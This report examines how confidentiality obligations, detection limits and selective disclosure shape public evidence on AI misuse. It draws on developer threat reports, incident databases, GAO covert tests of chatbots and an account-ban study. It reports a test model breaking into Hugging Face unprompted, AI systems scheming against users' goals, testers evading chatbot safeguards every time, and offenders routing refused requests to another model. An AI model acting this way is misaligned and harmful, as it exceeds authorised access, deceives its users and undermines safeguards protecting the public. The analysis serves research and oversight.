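# How confidentiality obligations shape the public evidence on AI misuse

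## What AI misuse is and who can see it

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or to break the law or the provider's rules. People have used chatbots to write scam messages and to build malware. The companies that run these systems catch some of this misuse, and a few publish accounts of selected cases. The public evidence on AI misuse is everything about it that outside researchers, journalists and legislators can read and cite. It consists of these company accounts, court papers, news stories and the databases that researchers compile from them.

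Companies contribute little to the public evidence on AI misuse. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 publicly recorded AI incidents to the US securities filings of the companies involved, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. That figure covers all AI harms, not just misuse, so it is only a rough guide to how much misuse companies report. Companies stay silent partly by choice and partly because of obligations, the most important of which come from privacy law, contracts with customers, government classification, and open investigations. How much those obligations distort what the public knows about misuse, and whether better arrangements exist, depends first on who holds which information.

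### Misuse and unintended model actions

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a clear case of misuse, in which ChatGPT did what its users asked. A network, very likely in Cambodia, used the chatbot to invent dating profiles, translate messages to scam victims, and forge passports and legal notices.

In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and did so "on its own", according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in to models that resorted to illegitimate strategies for solving hard tasks. This was an unintended model action, meaning harmful or unauthorised behaviour by an AI system that no user asked for.

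The difference is where the harmful aim comes from. In misuse, it comes from the user. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that a system which follows instructions perfectly therefore offers no protection when the instruction itself is harmful. The two can also occur together. A criminal might tell an AI agent to break into one company, and the agent might then attack three more that nobody had mentioned.

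Public records often mix misuse with malfunction. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts a widely borrowed definition of an AI incident from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The definition covers events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to certain harms. That includes both scammers using AI and a runaway model, so a count of AI incidents includes more than misuse.

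Because the definition of misuse includes the words "or the provider's rules", what counts as misuse can differ between companies. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes five cases of scientists whose biological research could have served weapons as well as medicine. Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm, but it says they got around its controls on access from countries where it offers no service. A company with other rules might have counted some of the same people as ordinary customers, which is one reason to be careful when comparing cases from different developers.

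### One fraud, five partial views

An invented case shows how knowledge of a single crime gets divided. A software firm sells online shops an assistant that drafts and translates messages to their customers. The firm pays a developer, the company that trained the underlying model, for access, and the developer runs the model on servers rented from a cloud host. A fraud ring posing as a furniture shop signs up for the assistant and generates several thousand polite messages about nonexistent refunds, each asking the recipient to confirm bank details. A retired nurse answers one and loses €8,000.

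The software firm here is a deployer, meaning a business or public body that builds a service on a developer's model or uses the model in its own work. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, uses the word differently. It lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited one of Meta's AI systems as deployers, a label that Allmendinger and colleagues chose not to follow. This report calls the ring a user, not a deployer.

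| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prompts and outputs arriving under the deployer's account, if it keeps them, and any alarms from its automatic filters | The ring's sign-up and payment details; whether anyone fell for the messages |
| Cloud host | The volume, timing and billing of the traffic | Ordinarily, what the messages said |
| Deployer | The ring's account, payment cards and network addresses, and perhaps its message history | Other services the ring uses; where the money went |
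| Police | The nurse's statement, bank records, and whatever companies hand over on request | That a chatbot wrote the message, unless somebody tells them |
| Victim | One message and one empty account | Who sent it, how they wrote it, how many others received it |

Some deployers instead buy the model through the cloud host, in which case the host may hold the traffic while the developer holds little or none of it.

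A developer can learn far more about the criminals who use its products than about their victims. In the Cambodian case, OpenAI could read the network's internal records of staff debts and disciplinary fines, as well as conversations that referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. Few police forces get that view of a scam compound. But OpenAI could not tell how much money the network took. It inferred from the scammers' messages that they might have contacted hundreds of targets, and it found mentions of individuals losing thousands of dollars, which it could not verify. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, where scammers were messaging their targets, rather than with anything OpenAI had noticed itself.

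Those scammers held ChatGPT accounts directly. When there is a deployer in between, as in the furniture-shop case, misuse is harder for the developer to see because the ring's prompts arrive mixed with those of every honest shop that uses the assistant.

Offenders can also split their work between developers. Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Claude is not on sale. Its operator built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic could see the mechanism because Claude wrote much of the code, but the competitor received the most sensitive prompts.

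Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, conclude that no single actor can see all the signs of harm, because they are spread across partner companies, cloud providers and the developers of downstream applications. Other industries have the same problem and have made some effort to combine their records. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, give the example of collisions between commercial aircraft and birds or other wildlife in the United States. By one estimate, the aviation regulator's systems capture 91% of these collisions. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff alone add details to 7% of the reports others have already filed. Nobody combines records this way for the furniture-shop ring, so the nurse's bank statement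 and the ring's prompts could sit in two archives for years without anyone learning that they belong to the same crime.

### The four disclosure filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes entry into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. Two of them, capture (whether the editors pick up a report) and scope (whether it fits their definitions), are specific to the databases. The other four, detection, attribution, recording and disclosure, apply to any route by which a case might reach the public.

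Detection requires harm and somebody in a position to notice it. The nurse notices when her money has gone. The thousands of people who deleted the message have nothing they would think to report, and the ring won't report its own fraud. Mengesha and colleagues concede that deliberate harm strains their whole method because "attackers declare nothing, and failed attacks go unreported". The developer runs automatic filters over its traffic, but a fraudulent refund message looks much like a real one. Anthropic had this trouble with a Russian buyer of restricted goods, whose quote requests and supplier searches each seemed mundane. Claude refused nine out of ten of an Iranian malware builder's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards performed less consistently once the user broke the work into small, innocent-looking pieces.

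Human reports remain important even to heavily automated companies. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study by Yan and colleagues (2025) of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the cases. Those were operational incidents, not crimes, so the percentage may not carry over to misuse. If anything, I expect automated monitors to do worse against people who are trying to hide.

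The next step is attribution, which in the framework means that somebody recognises the harm as an AI failure. That wording suits accidents better than misuse, since nothing failed in the furniture-shop case. For misuse, the test is whether somebody recognises that an AI system played a part. (Security investigators use "attribution" to mean identifying the culprit.) The police file the nurse's complaint as bank fraud, and a well-written message doesn't show whether an AI wrote it. The deployer could make the connection, but only if someone sends it the text to compare with its logs. Even a developer that holds all the evidence can mislabel an incident at first. OpenAI initially understood the Hugging Face break-in primarily as a security issue, and only later as a case of models pursuing their tasks by illegitimate means.

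A case passes the recording filter only if someone makes a record and the record survives. Suppose the deployer deletes message histories after thirty days and the nurse goes to the police in the sixth week. The police file doesn't mention the AI, and the one record that showed the AI's part is gone. Under some contracts, which provide for zero data retention, the developer would never have kept a record. Records that survive often stay private. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases depend on voluntary contributions and so usually lack sensitive material, such as a model's written reasoning, that investigators would need to work out how an incident happened.

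To pass the disclosure filter, a record has to reach someone who will report it. Suppose the nurse complains quickly, the deployer finds and closes the account, and the developer's investigators recover the prompts. Two companies and a police unit then know that a fraud ring used a chatbot to steal from people, but the public does not. Mengesha and colleagues expect a case to have good odds of reaching a database when it is sudden, dramatic, unmistakably about AI, and happens to a vocal English-speaking victim. They expect lower odds for terrorism cases, which authorities suppress for national security reasons, and the lowest for slow or diffuse harms where those who know have an incentive to keep quiet. By these criteria, an €8,000 refund scam with an embarrassed victim would not have good odds.

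Each filter removes some of the evidence that passed the one before, and what remains can be too little to support even a simple judgement. Mengesha and colleagues tried to establish from public sources whether particular harms were getting better or worse, and could not classify either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

### Forbidden, unseen and chosen silence

Suppose the developer publishes a few paragraphs about the ring in a threat report, its account of selected misuse cases that it found and stopped. The account leaves out the deployer's name, the victims' losses and the wording of the prompts. These omissions look alike to a reader, but they have different causes. The developer's contract forbids it to name the deployer. The developer never had figures for the losses. It could have printed the prompts, but withheld them so that other fraudsters couldn't copy them.

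Silence is hardest to document from outside when disclosure is forbidden, because the obligation itself can be secret. For instance, a non-disclosure order legally prohibits a company from revealing that the authorities have asked it for data.

Hidden misuse leaves traces when something goes wrong for the offender. The platform for life-science researchers that Anthropic uncovered had used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content of its traffic. Anthropic's investigation began when a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. That request would normally have gone through the platform. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero-retention terms. Anthropic knows that this traffic exists, but that does not mean it can describe the contents.

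Developers choose to withhold information about misuse for several reasons, some of them respectable. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries in its biological cases, saying that identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. It named chikungunya, avian influenza and the orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox), but said it was withholding the specific agents and research techniques, presumably to avoid helping imitators. A developer may also want to protect trade secrets, such as how its detection works, which could help other criminals evade it. Companies also have a self-interested reason to stay silent, since they don't like announcing that criminals use their products. Wei and Heim warn that a voluntary scheme for reporting to a regulator will fail if companies expect to be fined for what they report.

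When AI companies report no misuse of a particular kind, outsiders often cannot tell whether there were no cases, the companies could not see them, or the companies were not allowed or not willing to discuss them. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. Anthropic's publication removes a little of this uncertainty by showing that no rule prevented at least one American developer from describing such cases with the names removed.

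The distinction matters because each sort of silence calls for a different remedy. Legislators can relax a prohibition or create a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who report in good faith from some or all of the legal consequences, but neither helps if nobody collected the data. A duty to publish may overcome a developer's reluctance, but the developer can't publish the nurse's bank statement if it never had it. The sorts of silence can also overlap. Developers agree to zero data retention and to many confidentiality clauses, usually because customers want them, so a developer that truthfully says its contracts prevent disclosure may have helped to write those contracts.

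The four sets of obligations take effect at different filters. Customer contracts can act earliest, at detection and recording, by limiting what the developer monitors and stores, and their confidentiality clauses also restrict disclosure. Privacy law affects recording by restricting how long a company may keep personal data, and disclosure by restricting what the company may say about an identifiable user. Classification mainly restricts disclosure, though it can also block attribution when an intelligence agency knows that attackers used AI and the victim does not. Open investigations and court orders affect disclosure, and often they only delay it. In the furniture-shop case, a contract could keep the developer from noticing the crime at all, whereas a police investigation could keep it from the public only after someone had found it.

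## Developers' own case reports and counts

AI developers publish evidence of misuse as case reports and counts. Case reports describe particular offenders and what they did, while counts give the number of accounts banned, reports filed or techniques observed. A good case report can establish that a kind of misuse happens, sometimes in great detail. Estimating how common it is requires a count and the total number of users, conversations or investigations to compare it with. Developers rarely publish these totals.

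### How Anthropic chose its cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which includes the chikungunya case, describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven parts cover hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biology, conventional weapons and illicit distillation (covertly harvesting a model's answers to train a rival model). Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and calls them the most notable and novel activity it has identified.

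The unusual mix of cases supports that warning. There are ten surveillance cases, nine influence operations, six weapons cases, five biology cases and one scam. If this were a random sample, security agencies and their contractors would be abusing Claude about ten times as often as fraudsters, which is very unlikely. Investigators learn little from another romance scam, so they have little reason to write it up.

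How Anthropic learns of misuse also affects which cases it can choose to report. It found seven of the nine influence operations through its own detection and investigation. The other two began with tips. One, from OpenAI, led to a Kenyan marketer who was generating political tweets in batches of fifty. The other, from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, concerned a Russian-speaking operator who fed propaganda to a radio station in the Central African Republic. Outside groups send tips about what they monitor, so Anthropic has to detect an equally large operation itself if it takes place in a country that nobody monitors.

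Anthropic rated eight of the nine operations on the Breakout Scale, a standard measure of how far propaganda spreads, which runs from one (a single community on a single platform) to six. Seven scored three or lower, and only the radio operation reached four. These scores are weak evidence that AI propaganda mostly fails, because Anthropic sees the operations while their staff are still writing the material and loses sight of them once the material goes out. It also banned several before they could find an audience. Anthropic linked one platform, aimed at Malaysian voters, to a technology company in Istanbul. The platform's dashboard showed engagement figures in the millions for one Malaysian official's account, but Anthropic could not check whether those figures were real.

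Anthropic gives something like a denominator only for biology. It searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm. This is much more informative than the five case studies alone, and would be more so if Anthropic had said how many efforts had that potential. The search also covered only institutions that Anthropic already suspected, so it can't show how often anyone else does such work.

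Outsiders can check a case more easily when the developer publishes indicators of compromise, technical traces such as domain names or file fingerprints that let others detect the same attacker. Anthropic published some and shared others privately. For a Chinese studio whose dating apps had AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, it published the studio's web domains, a network address, the internal names of two apps and a list of brands, but gave the publisher identities behind the apps directly to Apple and Google. For a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites, it published a sample of the sites and said the full list was available separately.

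Private sharing makes sense when only one or two companies can act on the information. Apple can remove an app whether or not the public knows who published it. But a researcher who wants to find out what else that publisher sells needs the same details Apple received.

### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has a different mix of seven cases: four influence operations, two scams, and a suspected attempt to recruit US officials through a fake consultancy. OpenAI presents them to illustrate how offenders "typically use AI" alongside websites and social media accounts. The other company calls its own cases untypical, but neither company says how many it had to choose from. For most of its cases, OpenAI also doesn't count the accounts involved, writing that it banned "a cluster" or "a small set" of them.

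An exact number of accounts might not help much. One of OpenAI's February cases involves a single account, used by someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Later the same user had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports described an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. A table of banned accounts would show only one account for this case. This is a strong argument for case reports, because a count could not have shown that the campaign apparently went ahead despite the refusal.

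Over the rest of 2026 OpenAI also published shorter reports on single subjects. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, describes two clusters of accounts, probably Chinese, one of which generated comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, describes an attempt to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models. Both reports may be accurate, but they concern attacks on OpenAI's commercial interests, which a company has more reason to publicise than cases in which its product hurt somebody else.

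OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* followed in October and covered one Russian and one Iranian operation. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that OpenAI rated them four and five out of six for severity. In February OpenAI had put two other operations at the low end of category four. There are too few ratings to tell whether propagandists got better at using AI in those eight months or OpenAI happened to catch a more successful operation.

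When a developer names an organisation, reporters and the people involved can check the developer's account. OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts in August 2026 for promoting a think tank, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, found that researchers listed as affiliated with it denied the connection. The Russian operation in OpenAI's October report ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for, and much of what it published was their own research rather than AI output. Without knowing this, a reader would probably overestimate how much the operation depended on ChatGPT.

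Google starts from known offenders rather than from suspicious conversations. Its threat-intelligence group already tracks government-backed hackers for its security customers, and in January 2025 it published a report on what those groups had asked its Gemini models. It found that Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of all use by the influence operators it tracked. This is a true proportion, but its denominator includes only operators Google already knew about, not newcomers with no record. In its later reports, Google uses the security industry's standard names for hacking groups, and it puts many of the indicators in a collection for registered users of its threat-intelligence service.

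Microsoft is a cloud host and a security company, so it often sees an attack from the victim's side. In July 2026 it described how hackers had used hotel Wi-Fi systems to steal guests' data and infect their devices. Two months later Anthropic described the same method from the attackers' side, as the work of a Russian espionage group that had automated much of its operation with Claude. Microsoft's account makes Anthropic's more credible because the two companies were looking at different evidence, but few misuse cases have a second source like this.

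### The dispute over the November 2025 espionage report

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about thirty organisations. It said Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Many people cited the campaign as the first large cyberattack run mostly by AI.

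The report contained no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses and files the hacking group used. Reports on hacking groups normally list these so that other companies can search their own records for them. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, immediately complained about the omission. It also left sceptics with nothing to check, and some dismissed the whole report as marketing.

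Anthropic said in the report that it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so the people who most needed the details may well have had them. A technical reply is that file fingerprints would have identified the group's tools and not the group, because ordinary security testers use the same tools. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic study, explains that the group ran Claude Code on a standard hacking system and connected it to open-source tools. Fingerprints also expire faster than they used to. The Russian group in Anthropic's September 2026 report had AI agents that checked whether security products detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected.

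These replies explain why indicators might not have stopped the next attack, but they are a weaker answer to the sceptics. An old network address won't block an attacker who has moved on, but a victim can still search for it in logs from the time of the attack and confirm that the attack happened. Anthropic seems to have accepted at least part of the criticism, since its September 2026 report includes indicators for several of its hacking cases. The public still knows about the November 2025 operation largely on Anthropic's word.

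### What 832 banned accounts can show

Guru and colleagues tried to move from individual cases to statistics by studying 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They selected these from the larger set of accounts banned for such activity because Anthropic had enough detail about what those accounts did.

The activity on each account was summarized and matched to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. Most of the 832 offenders wanted help with preparation, with 560 using Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading between computers in a network they had already broken into.

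The researchers also gave each offender a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Security analysts more often multiply such factors, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them to avoid this. They give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally builds a working exploit that could spread by itself. Multiplying would give this case a zero because the user has no harmful intent, even though the exploit is dangerous. The drawback of adding is that the score measures how worrying a case looks and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

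Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), as did the number of techniques an offender used (0.27). The November 2025 espionage group scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk offenders used. It was exceptional because it had Claude chain the steps of an attack together without a person directing each one. Lateral movement was the best single marker of a dangerous offender. The 54 people who used Claude for it scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for all offenders.

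The main finding is that the share of offenders who scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as evidence that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated things, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Better detection could have contributed a lot to the rise in the share of caught offenders who are serious. Suppose that 1,000 minor and 1,000 serious offenders use Claude in each half of the year, and that their behaviour never changes. In the first half, Anthropic catches 200 of the minor offenders and 100 of the serious ones, so a third of those it catches are serious. It then improves its detectors for serious attacks, and in the second half it catches 200 minor offenders and 256 serious ones, so 56% are serious. Anthropic would only have had to become about two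 and a half times better at catching serious offenders, relative to minor ones, to produce the whole trend.

How the researchers picked accounts could skew the results in the same direction. Someone who runs Claude Code inside a compromised network for a week leaves far more detail than someone who asks three questions about phishing, and so is more likely to be included in the study. And because the score includes the model's contribution, the same person making the same requests would score higher after Anthropic released a more capable model.

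Guru and colleagues reasonably counter that the techniques changed as well. Looking up accounts on a victim's system became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while phishing fell by 8.6%. Offenders were apparently moving from preparing attacks to carrying them out. These changes fit their explanation, but they would also appear if the detector had got better at noticing live attacks. The study is good evidence that unskilled people now use AI inside networks they have broken into. It is much weaker evidence about how fast their numbers are growing, because a changing share among selected accounts doesn't measure how many offenders there are.

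Some of the study's results also appear in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which many security professionals read. The figures that appear in both come from the same 832 accounts, so they are not independent evidence.

### Bans and reports to child-protection authorities

Anthropic's transparency page lists about 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025 alone, about 1,700 times the 832 accounts in the cyber study. Most of those bans probably had nothing to do with hacking, and many may not have involved harm at all, because companies also ban accounts for sharing passwords, failing an identity check or logging in from an unsupported country.

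In November 2026, users on Reddit and in Chinese developer forums complained that OpenAI had suddenly suspended large numbers of ChatGPT accounts, some of them on the $200-a-month plan. The Chinese financial news site 每经网 reported that OpenAI gave no total and no specific reason (*ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户*, 2026). OpenAI's support staff said they couldn't handle appeals in a public forum because these involved account information. That is a fair reason not to discuss one person's account, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't publish the total, which would have identified nobody.

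Even an accurate total would count accounts and not people or harm. The cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 show how far apart these can be:

- One subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service.
- One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news.
- A Russian team designing a swarm of attack drones had nine accounts, and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.
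- The AI company Moonshot reached Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, largely to answer its own customers' questions and collect the replies.

Moonshot's operation involved more than five thousand times as many accounts as the one in Mali, but few people would say it was worse by the same factor.

Developers also report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports. American online services must report this material when they become aware of it. NCMEC received about 67,000 reports connected to generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Those totals alone do not show that offenders took up AI image generators on an enormous scale.

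Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had filed the vast majority of the 2025 reports, after scanning data it had collected to train AI models. The abuse material it found was already on the internet and had not necessarily been made with AI. NCMEC said it couldn't act on these reports because Amazon had not told it where the material came from. So most of the million reports were not about AI misuse in the usual sense, and they gave the police nothing to investigate.

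Reports about users are rising too. OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. They cover both uploads of abuse images and attempts to generate new ones. ChatGPT gained users in that year, and OpenAI expanded its capacity to review and report. User growth alone probably doesn't explain a 79-fold increase, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much came from more offenders and how much from more thorough reporting.

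AI usage is growing so fast that most comparisons of case counts between years are misleading. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of insurance for AI, that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300% in 2025. If misuse had grown in proportion, the number of cases would have more than quadrupled with no change in the rate. Trout and colleagues therefore compare an index of incidents with an index of usage, and discuss the biases in each. Developers could do this far more accurately for their own products, because they know how many conversations they host.

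### Summaries of conversations, and whom they hide

A developer could in principle avoid the problem of selected cases by studying all its conversations, or a random sample, and publishing what people do, but privacy is an obstacle. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool meant to get around this obstacle, and tried it on a million Claude conversations. An AI model first reduces each conversation to a few short descriptions, such as its topic and the task, leaving out personal details. The tool then groups similar descriptions, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or too few different users, and a final check looks for private information that has slipped through. Analysts can read the group summaries without opening any conversations.

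Anthropic has since used Clio for a series of reports on how people use Claude at work. In September 2025, OpenAI published a large study of ChatGPT use in which automatic classifiers labelled the messages, so no researcher had to read them. These studies are far more representative than any threat report, but the minimum group size seriously limits what they can show about rare and severe misuse.

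Suppose a developer hosts 100 million conversations in a month and analyses a random 1% of them. It publishes a group only if the sample contains at least 50 of its conversations, from at least 20 accounts.

| Misuse | Accounts | Conversations in the month | Expected in the sample | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund scams | 2,000 | 40,000 | 400, from about 360 accounts | Yes |
| One propagandist with many accounts | 29 | 14,500 | 145, from about 29 accounts | Yes, as if 29 people |
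| Twelve unrelated labs making a virus more dangerous | 12 | 3,600 | 36, from about 11 accounts | No |
| One engineer building a national phone-tapping system | 1 | 3,000 | 30, from 1 account | No |

The two most alarming cases disappear because they involve twelve accounts and one account, and the minimum is twenty. Analysing every conversation instead of 1% wouldn't change this. The tool might instead fold the labs' conversations into a larger group. If that group had 30,000 sampled conversations about biology, the labs would make up 0.12% of it, and its title would be something like "help with biology research".

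Stricter forms of privacy make this limitation a mathematical guarantee. In 2025 Google researchers proposed Urania, a tool similar to Clio but with differential privacy. In its simplest form, differential privacy means that adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>, where the designers choose ε. If ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. If the tool had a one-in-a-million chance of mentioning nerve agents when nobody had asked about them, a single conversation about them could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million. Ten such conversations could raise it by a factor of at most *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, to 2.2%. A tool with this guarantee cannot reliably report something that happened only once, however serious it was.

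Misuse can be hard to detect even in a large group of conversations. The Chinese dating apps sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks, enough to pass any plausible threshold for group size. But Anthropic found that the instructions given to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play app, and that the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange. A tool that summarises conversations one at a time would probably have classified these as companionship.

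Anthropic designed Clio so that authorised safety staff could trace a suspicious group back to the accounts behind it, which readers of the published results cannot do. The thresholds in those results are therefore a choice about what to disclose, and there is a good reason for it. Publishing a group of one titled "phone interception software for Mali's three mobile networks" would have gone a long way towards identifying the consultant in Bamako. A similarly specific title would do the same to an innocent user with an equally unusual job.

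## Evidence gathered outside the developers

Outsiders do not need a developer's consent to collect news stories, test a chatbot, search the web for traces of AI systems, or count complaints from victims. Each method can reveal misuse that no developer has described, but each has large blind spots.

### Incident databases

Three public databases hold most of the recorded AI incidents, and all three draw mainly on the news. Editors choose the entries in the AI Incident Database and in AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. The OECD's monitor instead groups news reports into clusters, including some about dangers that have not yet harmed anyone. Allmendinger and colleagues combined the three databases, then removed duplicates and harmless events, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came only from the OECD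 monitor.

The number of cases depends heavily on which database a researcher uses. Mengesha and colleagues searched two databases for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Most such cases are not misuse, but misuse cases enter the databases in the same way. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

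The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Three of the twelve described safety tests, and another was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. That entry and one other raised the estimated number of harms for 2025 from a handful to between 10,000 and 110,000. A company that publishes such a figure can therefore look far worse in a database than a competitor that publishes nothing.

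The databases give only a lower bound, which in this case was too low to be much use. Mengesha and colleagues also used surveys and usage data to estimate that there were 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations about self-harm grew even faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell. The calculation relied on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Outsiders could estimate a rate only because a developer had given them a figure from which to work out the denominator.

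Databases are better at showing that a particular harm has happened, and they let researchers compare the public record with what companies disclose. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted 1,901 of the incidents and 18,229 company filings into the same 24 types of risk, then checked whether each company had disclosed the relevant type before the incident and in its next filing. In 950 cases the company had disclosed it neither time, in 845 both times, and in 99 only after the incident.

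Companies often leave misuse out of the risks they disclose to investors. They never disclosed the relevant risk in 42% of the incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation, most of which involved someone misusing an AI system, for example to run deepfake adverts on Facebook. For disinformation and surveillance, the share was 97%. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that harm to scam victims rarely costs the AI company anything, partly because the law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. If they are right, confidentiality explains little of this non-disclosure. A company can warn investors about deepfake scams in general without naming a customer or a victim, but it has no duty to do so if the scams don't threaten its profits.

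The study's definition of disclosure is generous to companies, because a vague warning about a type of risk counts even if it doesn't mention the incident. The study also leaves out private companies. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, and about three quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the US regulator.

Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents; journalists or other outsiders had already made the rest public. A case that only the company knows about is in neither the filings nor the databases, so the study can measure how much of the public record companies confirm, but not how many other cases they know about.

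### Covert tests by the US government

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates the government's work for Congress, covertly tested four of the most widely used chatbots: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out a serious attack, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted in every case by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account, but the testers got past them every time. GAO then checked through research, surveillance and expert interviews that the information was viable.

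GAO names the four chatbots but reports their results under randomly assigned letters, A to D. Readers know that all four failed but not which result belongs to which company. This anonymity is defensible because each chatbot faced only one of two scenarios, so a public ranking would have compared companies that took different tests. However, outsiders can't check later whether a particular company has fixed the weakness GAO found in its product. Company officials generally told GAO that they would keep improving safety, but the anonymous results make it hard to hold them to that.

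The tests are strong evidence that a determined person can get past the safeguards, but they don't show how often anyone does, because the testers were government investigators with no intention of attacking anything. One scenario per chatbot is also too few to estimate a failure rate. And a viable plan from a chatbot doesn't by itself show that the chatbot made the attack easier than a search engine and a few weeks of reading would have.

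A covert tester looks just like an offender to the company being tested. If a company suspended an account during GAO's tests, it presumably counted the suspension in its statistics as a ban for dangerous activity. Incident databases can also list tests as incidents, and three of the entries found in the search for self-harm cases were tests.

### Posts and public traces

Some evidence comes from users who post what an AI system did. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for AI systems that secretly pursued goals their users had not given them. They collected 3.4 million posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. A fast, cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A more capable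 model then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. The 895 posts that scored at least 5 described 698 separate incidents.

The incidents in this study are unintended model actions, not misuse. The scoring model had instructions to treat misuse by users as noise, so the study is relevant here only for its method. The method finds cases that the news misses, since the AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of the same incidents. It is less reliable for measuring trends. Incidents increased by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first filter increased by a factor of only 1.7. But companies released several new AI agents during those months, and nobody outside those companies knows how much people used them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that without usage figures they can't say whether the models became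 more inclined to scheme.

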